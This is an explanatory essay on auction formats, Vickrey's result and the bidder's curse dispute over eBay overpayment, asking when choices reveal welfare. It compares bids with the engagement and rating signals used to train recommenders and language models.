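# When behaviour is a poor guide to welfare: auction evidence and AI systems trained on what users do

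## Auction formats, bids and what a choice can reveal

An auction is a sale in which buyers compete by naming prices. It leaves an exact record of each buyer's actions, which economists use to estimate how much people value things. Companies that run recommendation feeds and chatbots similarly treat clicks, viewing time and ratings as evidence of what users want, and they train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on that evidence. In both settings people sometimes act in ways they later regret, and their behaviour is then a poor guide to their welfare.

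In The Billfold's *The Cost of Attending My First Auction* (2017), a woman whose dining table had fallen apart describes going to a furniture auction with a budget of $1,000. She looked at all the sets, fell for a rosewood one with pink 1970s upholstery, and decided it was hers before the bidding began. Somebody else bid on it too, and she won at $2,000. The auction house's 25 percent fee brought the bill to $2,500. Two years later she loved the set, but she thought she had very probably paid more than it was worth, preferred not to work out how much more, and did not trust herself at another auction.

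An analyst who had only the auction house's records would conclude that the set was worth at least $2,500 to her. Her budget suggests $1,000, but she chose that figure on impulse and without research, so it is weak evidence too. Her welfare depends on her considered preference, which is what she would want if she were informed, calm and able to reflect. Neither number establishes what that was. Anyone who designs an auction, or an AI system that learns from its users, likewise needs to know when behaviour is a fair measure of welfare. Auctions are a good place to start because theory gives exact conditions under which a bid equals the bidder's value.

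### How auctions run

Most of the theory concerns four formats. In an ascending auction, or English auction, bidders raise the price until only one of them remains, and that bidder pays the last price called. This is the format most people picture, and the one used to sell the dining set. In a descending auction, or Dutch auction, the auctioneer starts high and lowers the price until somebody accepts it, so the first bid ends the sale. *Auctions and Auction Fever* (Ku, 2000) gives flowers in the Netherlands, fish in Israel and tobacco in Canada as examples of goods sold this way. In the other two formats, each bidder submits one sealed bid without seeing the rest, and the highest wins. Under the first-price rule, the winner pays their own bid, as often happens with mineral rights on government land. Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

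Online auctions mix these forms. eBay asks buyers to enter the most they are willing to pay, then bids for them in small steps, just far enough to keep them in the lead (eBay help page, *Automatic bidding*). The step rises with the current price, from $1 between $25 and $99.99 to $100 at $5,000 and above. In *The Bidder's Curse*, Lee and Malmendier (2007) therefore treat eBay as a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid plus one step.

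Some buyers enter one small bid after another, as they would in a saleroom, instead of using the system as its designers intended. Be Connected's *How to bid at an eBay auction*, an Australian government guide, warns that other people's automatic bids often beat these small bids immediately. The US government's vehicle auction site accepts both kinds of bid. GSA's *Bidding* describes a "flat bid", which matches the current minimum, and a "proxy bid", which the system raises up to a ceiling. A ceiling may be the bidder's full value, but a flat bid shows only that she was willing to pay at least that much.

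Auctions also differ in how they end. A hard close stops the bidding at a fixed time, which allows sniping, the practice of bidding in the last seconds so that rivals cannot respond. A soft close extends the auction whenever a late bid arrives. eBay has long used hard closes, but Morton, in *Say Goodbye To Sniping?*, reports that the company announced it would move all auctions on its Australian site to a soft close, called Extended Bidding, from 17 August 2026. Each bid in the final minute resets the clock to 60 seconds, so the auction ends only when a minute passes without a bid. At the time of the announcement, eBay's help pages for the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany still described the feature as a limited test.

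An item has a private value if its worth depends on the buyer's own tastes and circumstances. Ku's example is an antique that the buyer means to keep and use. An item has a common value if it is worth the same to everybody but nobody yet knows how much. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, gives the example of drilling rights. The oil under a tract is worth the same to every company, but the companies' experts have to estimate how much there is, and some guess far too high and others far too low. Many goods have both kinds of value. The rosewood set had a private value as something to eat at and a common value as something to resell.

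### Vickrey's argument

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey showed that in a second-price auction with private values, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. For example, suppose a used camera is worth $100 to Ruth, $80 to Samir and $60 to Joan, and each submits a sealed bid for that amount. Ruth wins, pays the second-highest bid, Samir's $80, and gains $20.

Ruth cannot improve on this. If she bids $150 or $90, she still wins and pays $80. If she bids $75, Samir wins and she loses her $20 gain. Samir cannot do better either. If he bids $90, he still loses. If he bids $110, he wins the camera but pays Ruth's bid of $100, which is $20 more than it is worth to him.

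Let v be a bidder's value, b her bid, and m the highest bid among her rivals. If she wins, she pays m and gains v − m; if she loses, she gains nothing. She therefore wants to win when m is below v and lose when m is above v. Setting b equal to v ensures both.

- A bid above v changes the result only when m falls between v and b. She then wins at a loss of m − v.
- A bid below v changes the result only when m falls between b and v. She then misses a gain of v − m.

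This reasoning doesn't require Ruth to guess what the others will do, how rich they are or whether they are sensible. Her bid decides whether she wins but has no effect on what she pays, so she gains nothing by bidding below her value. The same reasoning applies to an ascending auction, where her best plan is to stay in until the price reaches v. A seller who opens the three sealed bids learns all three values. In the ascending auction, however, Joan drops out at about $60 and Samir at about $80, which ends the sale, so the seller learns only that the camera was worth at least $80 to Ruth. On eBay she would pay $81, and the price again wouldn't reveal the other $19 of her value.

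In a first-price auction, a bid does not directly reveal the bidder's value. If Ruth values the item at $100 and wins with a bid of $100, she gains nothing, so she has to bid less. How much less depends on what she expects Samir and Joan to bid. In the standard textbook case, all three know that values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and an upper limit, such as $120, and none of them minds risk. Each then does best by bidding two-thirds of their value, which for Ruth is about $67. An analyst can work back from $67 to $100 only by also knowing Ruth's beliefs about her rivals. A Dutch auction poses the same problem, since the bidder must decide when to stop the falling price without knowing when anyone else would.

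Under these assumptions, all four formats bring in the same revenue on average, so sellers need not care which one they use. In the camera example, the second-highest of three values averages $60. The highest averages $90, and two-thirds of that is also $60.

First-price auctions also show that regret alone does not prove a mistake. *Auctions with Anticipated Regret* gives the case of a bidder who values an object at $1,000, bids $900, wins, and then learns that the next bid was $50. She will probably wish she had bid about $850 less, yet $900 may have been the best bid given what she knew. The woman with the dining set had regrets because she thought she had stopped caring about her own limit during the auction, not because of anything she learned afterwards.

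### When a bid does not reveal a value

Vickrey's result describes what a bidder should do, and laboratory experiments test whether people do it. Experimenters assign the values, so a participant who will receive $8 for a token has no taste-based reason to bid $9. In the studies that Ku reviews, participants tended to bid their values in ascending auctions and above their values in second-price sealed auctions. Lee and Malmendier describe the overbidding as large and persistent in second-price experiments, and as smaller and temporary in ascending ones. The best strategy is the same in both formats. A likely reason for the difference is that bidders in an ascending auction can see that each step past their value is an offer to lose money, whereas a sealed bid that is somewhat too high usually costs bidders nothing, so they don't learn from the mistake.

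Ku reports a field experiment in which the economist David Lucking-Reiley sold collectors' trading cards online. Dutch auctions raised about 30 percent more than first-price sealed auctions, although the two are the same game in theory and most laboratory studies had found that Dutch auctions raised less. Whatever the reason, the format affected bids in a way that the buyers' values cannot explain.

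The payment rule can also make a bid misleading. Ku retells a classroom exercise in which a professor auctioned a $20 bill to executives on the condition that the top two bidders both pay. The bidding eventually reached $2,000. When the top bids were $19 and $20, the lower bidder would lose $19 by quitting but only $1 by winning at $21. Bidding $21 therefore made sense, but it revealed nothing about what the bill was worth to the bidder.

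A bid can also understate a bidder's value when she could buy the same item elsewhere. If an identical camera is on sale for $70, Ruth has no reason to bid $100, even if the camera is worth that much to her. Lee and Malmendier prove that a rational bidder in this position bids her value or the fixed price, whichever is lower, so we couldn't tell from a $70 bid that Ruth values the camera at $100. In their data on a board game, however, 42 percent of eBay auctions ended above a fixed price on the same website.

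With common values, the bidder does not know v. Her bid reflects an estimate of v and any allowance she makes for the chance that the estimate is too high. Thaler points out that when a first-price auction has more rivals, she must bid more to beat them, but she should also allow for a greater chance that she has overestimated if she wins. Working out the best bid is hard even for professionals, and if she gets it wrong, her bid reflects that error as well as the value.

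For questions of welfare, the most serious gap in Vickrey's argument is that it takes v as given. Vickrey shows that a careful bidder will report her value, but not which value that is if her figure was $1,000 on the drive to the auction and more than twice as much when a rival raised an arm. The Billfold's essayist describes the shift this way: "You are no longer seeking a bargain. You are seeking ownership." Her bid would be the same whether handling the furniture had taught her something about how much she would enjoy it, which would make the later figure the better one, or rivalry had pushed the figure up for an hour.

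### The revealed-preference assumption

Revealed preference is economists' term for the assumption that people's choices show what they want. In its basic form, if a person takes one option when another was available, the first is at least as good for that person as the second. Thaler opens his article by observing that economics differs from other social sciences in its belief that stable, well-defined preferences and rational choices can explain most behaviour. Economists use the assumption both to predict what people will do next and to judge whether they are better off, and these uses are easy to confuse. Whether people are glad of what they do hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a great deal for judging their welfare.

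Economists and engineers still have good reasons to rely on revealed preference. Auction houses and websites routinely record people's choices, whereas carefully interviewing millions of customers would be very expensive. Choices are also hard to fake. Anyone can tell a survey that a camera is worth $500, but a bidder who enters $500 may have to pay it, and eBay reminds its users that a bid is a contractual obligation. The third reason is moral, because disregarding a choice means claiming to know better than the chooser. An outsider who ruled that no dining set is worth $2,500 would be imposing their own taste on buyers. A critic of revealed preference should explain whose judgement will replace the chooser's.

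These reasons apply unevenly to AI systems. Clicks are even cheaper to collect than bids, but users have much less reason to think before clicking, because a mistake wastes a few seconds rather than the $1,500 that a mistaken bid can cost.

### Training on engagement and on ratings

A recommender is software that decides which posts, videos or products to show each user. Engineers usually train it on engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, viewing time, messages and return visits. They start with a log of past cases, such as a person watching four minutes of a particular video. The system predicts the outcome of each case and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After many millions of these adjustments, it can estimate how a user will respond to items they have never seen. It then ranks the candidates by predicted response and shows the top few, and the user's reactions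 go into the log for further training.

The training signal is the quantity that such a system learns to increase, and the choice of signal changes what people see. Suppose a user has a 20 percent chance of clicking on one video and would then watch for 3 minutes on average, and an 8 percent chance of clicking on another and would then watch for 10. Ranking by clicks puts the first video on top, while ranking by expected viewing time puts the second on top, because 0.8 minutes is more than 0.6. Neither ranking takes into account whether the user was glad to have watched.

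*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a simple model to show when engagement tracks welfare. A user goes through items one at a time. Each item is worth v̄ on average, compared with W for spending the same time elsewhere, and after each item there is a chance q that the user still wants more. If the user decides deliberately at every step, the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and yields a net benefit of (v̄ − W)/(1 − q). Raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles both the average session, from 10 items to 20, and the benefit. Such a user opens the app only if v̄ is at least W, so longer sessions mean happier users. This user is the counterpart of Vickrey's bidder, and the result depends just as heavily on the person being in control of the choice, a condition the paper goes on to drop.

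Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This makes them fluent but not helpful, so developers then train them on human ratings. Usually, people read two replies to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgements to give each reply a score r that predicts which replies people prefer. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is usually modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to choose either reply. If A scores one point higher, about 73 percent of raters would choose it, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 percent would.

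The language model then generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise the replies can turn into odd text that happens to score well. Some methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and some companies also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that users leave in ordinary conversations. Developers also train on mathematics and programming tasks where a computer can check the answer, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

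In both a rating and a bid, someone picks one option over another and the analyst infers a value from the pick. But Ruth bears the consequences of her bid, because she pays for the camera and takes it home. A hired rater compares two replies to a stranger's question about a rash or a lease, often in a few minutes, and never learns which reply would have served the stranger better.

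## Choosing a standard of welfare and testing bids against it

A tester needs some other measure of what a person wanted before calling their bid or rating a mistake. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the preferences that would explain a person's choices from "normative preferences", which represent the person's actual interests and are close to considered preferences. Its example is a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate such stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice may reflect a false belief about risk as much as a taste for risk.

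They list five warning signs that people's choices differ from their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. As an example of passive choice, 25 to 43 percent of employees at four companies were in the retirement plan six months after being hired when they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96 percent when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. An eBay bidder does not choose passively, but she faces many similar listings and seldom finds out whether she could have paid less. The signs suggest where choices and interests may differ, but measuring the difference requires a standard of welfare, and auction researchers have five to choose from.

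### Five standards

Experimenters can assign the value, as with the $8 token, so that any bid above it is too high. But Lee and Malmendier point out that inattention should play no role in such experiments, because participants have the value in front of them. Many participants are also beginners, whereas Podwol and Schneider (2011), in *Testing for Nonstandard Behavior in Auctions in the Presence of Unobserved Demand*, note that even the least experienced quarter of eBay bidders have taken part in dozens of auctions. They also cite laboratory studies in which people bid above their assigned values less often once they had lost money that way. Finally, an assigned value stays the same even if a bidder grows fond of the object, so it cannot help to decide whether bidders should trust a change in value that comes from such fondness.

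Outside the laboratory, a lower price for the same item can serve as the standard, because a buyer is better off getting a board game for $130 than for $140, whatever it is worth to her. This comparison detects only the failure to take the better price. It misses the error when a buyer pays $90 for a game she values at $50 and the shop charges $130. A buyer who pays $140 when the shop charges $130 fails the test, even if she values the game at $200 and is $60 better off than if she had gone without it. The test also requires that the two items are the same and that the buyer could have found the cheaper one.

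A limit set beforehand is useful because the bidder chooses it herself while calm. But she may know very little at that point, like the woman who picked $1,000 for a dining set without looking up any prices. If she exceeds her limit after examining the goods, she may have lost her self-control or learned something.

Later regret draws on more knowledge, since by then the buyer has lived with the purchase. But people also regret sensible bids that turned out badly, and an overpayment they never discover causes no regret. Beshears and colleagues describe six methods of inferring normative preferences, including asking people about their own preferences and looking at the choices they settle on after long experience. They consider none of the methods ideal and recommend using them together.

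The fifth standard is what people will pay for a commitment device, which restricts their own later choices. Beshears and colleagues give a numerical example that shows why anyone would pay. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and the person gives everything after today half weight. Looking ahead, she values the task at −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, so she plans to do it. On the day, she values it at −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so she puts it off. If she foresees this, she should be willing to give up as much as 1 unit today to bind herself. If she doesn't foresee it, she will pay nothing, although the restriction would change her behaviour just as much. A refusal to pay is therefore weak evidence that she has no self-control problem. A payment is better evidence that she has one, but it shows only which of her two preferences she held when she paid.

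### The dispute over "true" preferences

Anyone who ranks one of these standards above the bid needs a reason. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without making any claim about what a person wants deep down. They describe each decision as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options open to the person, given the information she has, and d is an "ancillary condition". This is a feature of the situation that may sway her but that an adviser would not count as part of the goods, such as the time of the decision or how the options are presented. They write x P* y if she never chooses y when x is available. An adviser may call a switch from y to x a clear improvement only if x P* y. They prove that P* has no cycles, so a series of clear improvements cannot lead a person back to where she started. They also prove that no other rule that always respects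 choice can settle more cases.

Suppose the woman with the dining set would pay up to $1,000 when deciding at home and up to $2,000 with a rival in the room. The verdicts at $900 and $2,200 are clear, because in both situations she would take the set at the lower price and refuse it at the higher one. At $1,500 her choices conflict, so P* does not rank buying the set against leaving it. To rank them, an adviser has to leave some of her choices out of the evidence, which Bernheim and Rangel call pruning. Some people would discard the choice made in the moment because they think temptation distorts it, while others would discard the choice made at a distance because they think people can appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot resolve this disagreement. They accept that an analyst may need to prune situations that confuse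 or manipulate the chooser, but want the grounds stated openly.

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject attempts to correct people's choices. They argue that economists use "welfare" to summarise what people would choose, which helps to explain why institutions take the form they do. They leave the question of whether those choices make people happy to other disciplines, and they regard improving people's preferences as therapy rather than economics. When a choice looks like a mistake, they reply that the analyst has probably misdescribed the options. If a buyer passes over a cheaper listing she didn't know about, then buying it was not one of her options, and her behaviour makes sense once the analyst allows for that. This reply guards against experts who call every choice they dislike an error. But if any lapse can count as a hidden constraint, no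 pattern of bids could show that an auction serves its bidders badly. A tester would still want to know whether somebody could easily remove the constraint.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object for a different reason in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that behavioural economists picture a rational agent with consistent preferences trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that this inner agent exists. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with full information, flawless reasoning and perfect self-control, he may still want whichever he sees first, because neither facts nor logic determine which he should want. In that case, correcting his errors would not uncover a stable preference.

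This seems right about many purchases, including the dining set. A calm and well-informed buyer might have no exact figure in mind, and a range would then describe her considered preference better. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim raises a related concern, that there are serious conceptual difficulties both in inferring well-being from choices and in measuring it directly. The objection is much weaker when the same boxed game is on sale at two prices, because a tester can say that people would rather pay $130 than $140 for it without assuming a complete hidden ranking.

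### The thrill of winning

People pay to play tennis and lose money at cards, and we don't usually call that spending a mistake, because they enjoy the game. A bidder who pays $10 above the shop price for a board game might likewise be paying for the excitement of the auction. The excitement is over by the time she has second thoughts, but she still had it, just as people who have left the cinema still had the pleasure of the film. On this view, a tester who counts the $10 as a loss leaves out part of what she bought.

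Lee and Malmendier model the thrill of winning as an amount π that a bidder gains only if she wins the auction. If the item is worth v to her and its fixed price is p, she bids π plus the lower of v and p. They also give a second reading, in which she believes in π during the auction but finds afterwards that it is zero. Her bid is the same under both readings, so we cannot tell from bids alone which is right. If π is real, it belongs in the calculation of who gained from the auction, and if it is an illusion, she has made a mistake.

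Beshears and colleagues discuss a similar problem with brands. If people feel good drinking Coke from a Coke bottle, it may not matter that they prefer Pepsi in a blind tasting. They are more suspicious when marketing leads investors to pay high fees for an index fund, since rival funds hold the same shares. The difference seems to be whether the buyer enjoys the extra she is paying for. A tester could ask bidders in advance what they would pay for the contest alone, and ask a week later what it was worth to them. If both answers are near $10, there is a good case for counting the thrill as welfare. There is a good case against it if bidders say beforehand that they would pay nothing and afterwards that they wish they had bought from the shop.

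### Why a rational bidder stops at the fixed price

Lee and Malmendier's test requires no estimate of anyone's value. It rests on their rule that a rational bidder bids her value v or the fixed price p, whichever is lower. Ruth, for example, values the camera at $100 and can buy it in a shop for $70. If she wins the auction, she gains v − m, where m is the highest rival bid. If she loses, she can buy from the shop and gain v − p, which is $30. Winning is better only when m is below $70, so she should bid $70. A bidder who values the camera at less than $70 would not buy it from the shop, so she should bid her value. As long as the shop is sure to have the camera after the auction, bidders who follow this rule never push the price above p.

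Suppose instead that the shop may sell out, and let α be the probability that it still has the camera after the auction. Losing the auction is now worth only α(v − p) to Ruth, so her best bid rises to v − α(v − p). That is $85 if α is one half, and her full value of $100 if the shop is certain to sell out. A single sale above the fixed price therefore doesn't prove that the buyer made an error.

The average price is more informative, because Ruth could have bought the camera for $70 before the auction began, gaining $30 for certain. Suppose she has an even chance of winning and α is again one half. If P is the average price she pays when she wins, entering the auction gains her ½(100 − P) + ½ × ½ × 30, which reaches $30 only if P is $55 or less. She should enter the auction only if she expects a substantial discount. Bidders who value the camera at less than $70 will not pay more than their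 value. Lee and Malmendier prove that the expected auction price must therefore be below the fixed price, even if going back to the fixed-price listing takes the bidder some time or trouble.

If Ruth overlooks or forgets the shop, this limit no longer applies. She bids $100, as she would in an ordinary second-price auction, and the price exceeds $70 whenever two such bidders compete.

### The board game and the wider sample

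The ideal test case is an item that many sellers auction while others offer it at a steady price on the same website. Lee and Malmendier found one in Cashflow 101, a board game meant to teach personal finance. From February to September 2004, two retailers sold new copies on eBay for $129.95, and later for $139.95. In those months, 807 bidders placed 2,353 bids in the 167 auctions the researchers kept in their sample.

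The final price was above the fixed price in 42 percent of these auctions, more than $10 above in 27 percent and more than $20 above in 16 percent, so rounding cannot explain the result. Auction sellers also charged more for shipping, $12.51 on average against $9.95 at one of the retailers, and with shipping included, 73 percent of auctions cost the winner more than the retailers' offer. These figures probably understate how many auctions attracted bids above the fixed price, because the winner pays roughly the second-highest bid, so the price exceeds the fixed price only if at least two people bid above it. The gap between bids and prices can be even wider in other formats. *Managing Bidder Learning in Retail Auctions* studies auctions in which every winner pays the lowest winning bid, so the price is too high only if all the winning bids are.

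Lee and Malmendier checked whether the auctioned copies were better in some way. The retailers sold only new games, included all the bonus items, took returns for six months and had far higher feedback scores. They also showed 99 students three descriptions without prices, one from a retailer and two from auctions. Of those who answered, half preferred the retailer's copy, 35 percent were indifferent and 15 percent chose one of the auctioned copies. Experienced winners overpaid about as often as inexperienced ones, paying more than the fixed price in 42.2 percent of cases, compared with 41.7 percent for winners with little eBay experience.

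The average auction price is less decisive evidence. It was $0.28 above the fixed price without shipping, which could easily be chance, and $2.69 above with shipping (95 percent confidence interval $0.19 to $5.20). Lee and Malmendier count even equal average prices as evidence against rational bidding, because under their theory auctions should be clearly cheaper on average.

To see whether the game was a special case, they collected a second sample of 1,929 auctions in 2007, covering twelve types of product from electronics to perfume. In this sample, 48 percent of auctions ended above a fixed price for what they took to be the same item. The average overpayment was about 10 percent, or 4.5 percent with shipping included. They matched most auctions to a fixed price recorded within half an hour of the close, but could not be sure that the cheaper offer had been available throughout the auction.

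### Testing the causes

If bidders overlook the cheaper offer, they should do so more often when it is further away on the screen. For each bid in the board-game data, Lee and Malmendier reconstructed the list of auctions and fixed-price offers available at that moment. Each extra row between an auction and the nearest fixed-price listing raised the auction's odds of receiving the bid by about 18 percent. For auctions whose price had just passed the fixed price, each extra row multiplied those odds by 1.4 to 2.

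The effect was clear for a bidder's first bid in an auction but not for later ones. Lee and Malmendier suggest that bidders consider the fixed price at first and then forget it. eBay's outbid notices had a link for raising the bid but none to the page that listed the alternatives. This explanation fits the data, but the distance test mainly shows that visibility matters, because a careless reader and one who reasonably stops after a few rows would both miss a distant listing.

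They also tested a version of the thrill hypothesis in which bidders become attached to an item while they are in the lead. If so, those who had led for longer should have been more likely to bid past the fixed price. But winners who paid too much had led for less time by their last bid (0.55 days) than other winners (0.74 days), and a regression that took account of earlier bids and prices found no significant relationship. This counts against attachment, and against the idea that people keep bidding to justify the time they have already spent. The test would not detect a sudden rush of rivalry in the last minute, which is better studied with experiments that vary excitement directly.

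The size of the overpayments is also hard to explain by a modest thrill of winning. Lee and Malmendier simulated auctions in which winning was worth an extra $0 to $10 to some bidders. No simulated bidder went more than $10 above the fixed price, but more than a quarter of the real auctions ended above that level. To account for the highest prices, the thrill would have to be worth $20 or more to at least two bidders in many auctions.

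Their survey offers some support for bidding fever. Of 216 respondents who had bought something on eBay, 42 percent said they had sometimes paid more than they originally planned, and about half of those later regretted it. The respondents were mostly Stanford students and were not the people who bid on the board game. The choice of standard matters here, because about 90 respondents had overpaid at some time judged by their plans, but only about 45 judged by regret. Those who paid more than planned without regretting it may have learned something that justified the higher price, enjoyed the contest, or never discovered what the item cost elsewhere.

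### The objection that searching is costly

All of this assumes that bidders could see the cheaper offer with almost no effort. In *The Bidder's Curse: Comment* (2016), Henry Schneider argues that this may not have been true, in which case the ordinary effort of searching could explain why people paid more than the fixed price. His earlier working paper with Podwol sets out much of the evidence.

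At the time, eBay's default search usually returned only listings whose titles contained every word the user had typed. Podwol and Schneider found 699 listings for "Batman Begins DVD", 265 when they added the year and 5 when they put "on" before "DVD". A user who typed an extra word could see an auction but miss a cheaper copy of the same film. In their own data on 551 auctions of new DVDs, 23 percent ended above the lowest fixed price, but the average auction was 18 percent cheaper, roughly as the rational model predicts.

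They then compared the titles. When the auction's title included "new" and the fixed-price listing's did not, 35 percent of auctions ended above the fixed price. When only the fixed-price title included the word, 16 percent did. A buyer who searched for "new" would have missed the fixed-price listing in the first case and the auction in the second, so search costs would produce this pattern. The evidence isn't conclusive because, as Podwol and Schneider acknowledge, sellers who write fuller titles might also be more reliable.

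They also re-examined the sample of assorted products. In 99 cases, Lee and Malmendier had matched the auction to a different item. For example, they matched an electric shaver costing $79.50 with shipping to a spare part costing $17.75. Removing these cases cut the average overpayment with shipping from 4.7 percent to 0.7 percent. A single book, *The Secret*, accounted for 12 percent of the sample, and without it the average auction was 3.8 percent cheaper than the fixed price. The buyers of that book did pay too much, but the average across many products depended heavily on this one.

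Podwol and Schneider removed the mismatches by keeping only auctions where both titles or neither contained "new". Of these, 38 percent still ended above the fixed price, although the average price was slightly below it. Overpaying was still common, but the average no longer contradicted the rational model.

The board-game evidence is harder to assess. Neither retailer's title contained the word "game", and both spelled "cashflow" as one word, so some searches might have missed them. Podwol and Schneider could not test this because their data did not include the auction titles. When they tried several likely searches in 2010, six years after the auctions, the number of results ranged from 21 to 150. *Search Costs and Equilibrium Price Dispersion in Auction Markets* (Backus, Podwol and Schneider, 2014) provides other evidence that search costs affect eBay prices, using a sharp change in how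 visible eBay's search tool made an auction to identify those costs.

Malmendier replied in *The Bidder's Curse: Reply* (2016) that Schneider's analysis and data confirm and complement the original paper's main findings. She concedes that neither his data nor hers can measure how much of the overpayment comes from search costs and how much from behavioural biases. She adds that the distinction matters for judging welfare and choosing policies, and proposes ways to draw it with better data. FORRT's replication atlas, an online record of repeated studies, lists the original paper as having one failed replication, based only on Schneider's comment. That entry oversimplifies the dispute, since the two economists disagree mainly about why people overpaid.

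### An experiment with a known search cost

In *Opportunity cost, inattention and the bidder's curse* (2017), Freeman, Kimbrough and Reiss had 64 students bid in pairs for an imaginary item that would be on sale afterwards at a fixed price, drawn at random between 0 and 50 units. A student could look up this price before bidding, but only by giving up 30 seconds of paid work moving sliders on a screen. The experimenters varied the pay from nothing to 6 units per slider, which changed how much a student gave up by looking up the price.

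When the work paid nothing, students looked up the fixed price 93 percent of the time, and 37 percent of all bids were above it. At the highest rate of pay, they looked it up only 10 percent of the time, and 59 percent of bids were above it. Auction winners who bid above the fixed price without looking it up earned 27 units on average, including their pay for the sliders. Freeman and colleagues calculate that they would have earned about 4 if they had looked up the price and bid exactly that amount. An observer who saw only the bids would have wrongly concluded that these winners had lost money by not checking the price.

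Search costs did not explain everything. Among the students who looked up the price when the work paid nothing, 35 percent still bid above it. Many of the informed bids missed the fixed price by only a few units, and a bid that is slightly too high often costs nothing when the winner pays the rival's bid. Freeman and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which participants could buy at a fixed price right up to the start of the auction, and only 4 of 359 bids exceeded it. A visible alternative seems to remove most of these bids in some settings and leave many in others.

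### When error and search cost look the same

Suppose a bidder pays $145 for a game that another seller on the site offers for $130, and that finding this offer would have taken $4 worth of her time. Her loss depends on what she had seen and what she had reason to believe, which the auction records don't show. If she had seen the offer earlier and forgotten it, her lapse cost her $15. If she had never seen it but could easily have guessed it was there, she lost $11 by not searching. If she had good reason to think another search had only a one in five chance of saving her $15, the search was worth $3 to her, less than the $4 of time it would have taken, and she was right not to make it.

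A tester who cannot tell these cases apart should still reject the revealed-preference reading, in which she wanted the auctioned copy at $145 more than the same game at $130, because in all three cases she made her last bid without comparing the two offers. The tester also shouldn't attribute the whole $15 to irrationality, since error could account for all, some or none of it. The report should give the price gap as a fact, the loss from error as a range, and the cost of searching as an assumption that others can dispute.

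Some remedies do not require knowing the cause. If eBay had shown her the $130 offer beside the button for raising her bid, she could have saved $15, whether she had forgotten the offer or sensibly stopped looking for it. If she was enjoying the contest, she could have kept bidding. A compulsory cap on bids would need much stronger evidence, because it would also stop people who knew about the cheaper copy and thought winning was worth the extra money.

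Showing the offer to a random half of bidders would also help separate the causes of overpayment. If that half made fewer bids above $130, the difference would show how much of the overpayment came from missing information. It would not show whether bidders had been careless or had sensibly decided that looking wasn't worth the effort. Researchers could ask those who saw the offer and still bid above $130 about the thrill of winning, both before the next auction and some days after it.

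## Finding out whether excitement and rivalry raise bids

Bidding fever is a rise in bids that comes from excitement, rivalry or time pressure during the auction. It may explain why a bidder pays $145 with a $130 offer in plain view, which neither oversight nor search costs can explain. Because the term covers several mechanisms, a designer who wants to fix an auction needs to know which one is raising bids. A longer countdown might help a hurried bidder, but it would do little for one who had come to think of the item as hers.

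### What each cause predicts

Suppose Ruth carefully sets a limit of $100 for a camera before an auction, then bids $120 against Samir. Researchers have proposed five main explanations, and each leads to a different prediction about when her bid should rise.

| Possible cause | Why Ruth bids $120 | What should raise her bid |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | She wants to beat Samir | A human opponent instead of a machine |
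| Time pressure | She has no time to think about the price | A shorter countdown, even against a machine |
| Attachment | She already feels that the camera is hers | More time in the lead, whoever the rival is |
| Escalation | Stopping would mean she had wasted her evening | More time and effort spent, whether or not she led |
| Fear of losing | Defeat would hurt more than victory would please | A description that presents defeat as giving something up |

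Rivalry and time pressure may both act through arousal, the bodily alertness that shows in a faster heartbeat and sweatier skin. If arousal itself raises bids, then arousal from a source unrelated to the auction, such as loud music, should raise them too.

Ruth may also have learned something from Samir's bids about what the camera would fetch elsewhere, in which case $120 could be the better figure. An experiment on bidding fever has to rule out this kind of learning. It also has to vary one cause at a time, because a long auction can at the same time give bidders more rivals, more time in the lead and more effort to justify.

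### Charity cows and competitive arousal

In the summer of 1999, Chicago displayed fibreglass cows on its streets and then auctioned them for charity. Ku reports that 75 cows sold online for an average of $18,051, against the auctioneers' average estimate of $3,217. Another 65 sold at a live auction for an average of $32,300, against an estimate of $4,081. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan used these sales to compare three explanations of why people bid past their own limits. The rational model predicts that people do this only for strategic reasons, such as having learned something from other people's bids. The escalation model predicts that those who have put in the most time are the most likely to do it. The "competitive arousal" model predicts that people do it in the heat of the moment, near the end and with only a few rivals left. Malhotra and Murnighan found considerable support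 for arousal, some for escalation and little for the rational model.

Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005) developed the idea in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*. In their model, rivalry, time pressure and an audience increase arousal, which makes it harder to decide calmly and carefully.

The cow prices are poor evidence for this model, since the buyers were also giving to charity and the auctioneers had little to base an estimate on. The timing of the bids is not much better as evidence. In an ascending auction the price is highest at the end, when most bidders have dropped out, so people who exceed their limits will usually do so late and with few rivals left, whatever their reason. Malhotra later varied rivalry and time pressure directly. Adam, Ku and Lux (2019) report in *Auction Fever* that both increased the desire to win, even when winning was costly and brought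 no advantage, and that this desire then raised bids. But they thought nobody had yet shown conclusively that arousal itself causes higher bids.

### Heart rates and the effect of the clock

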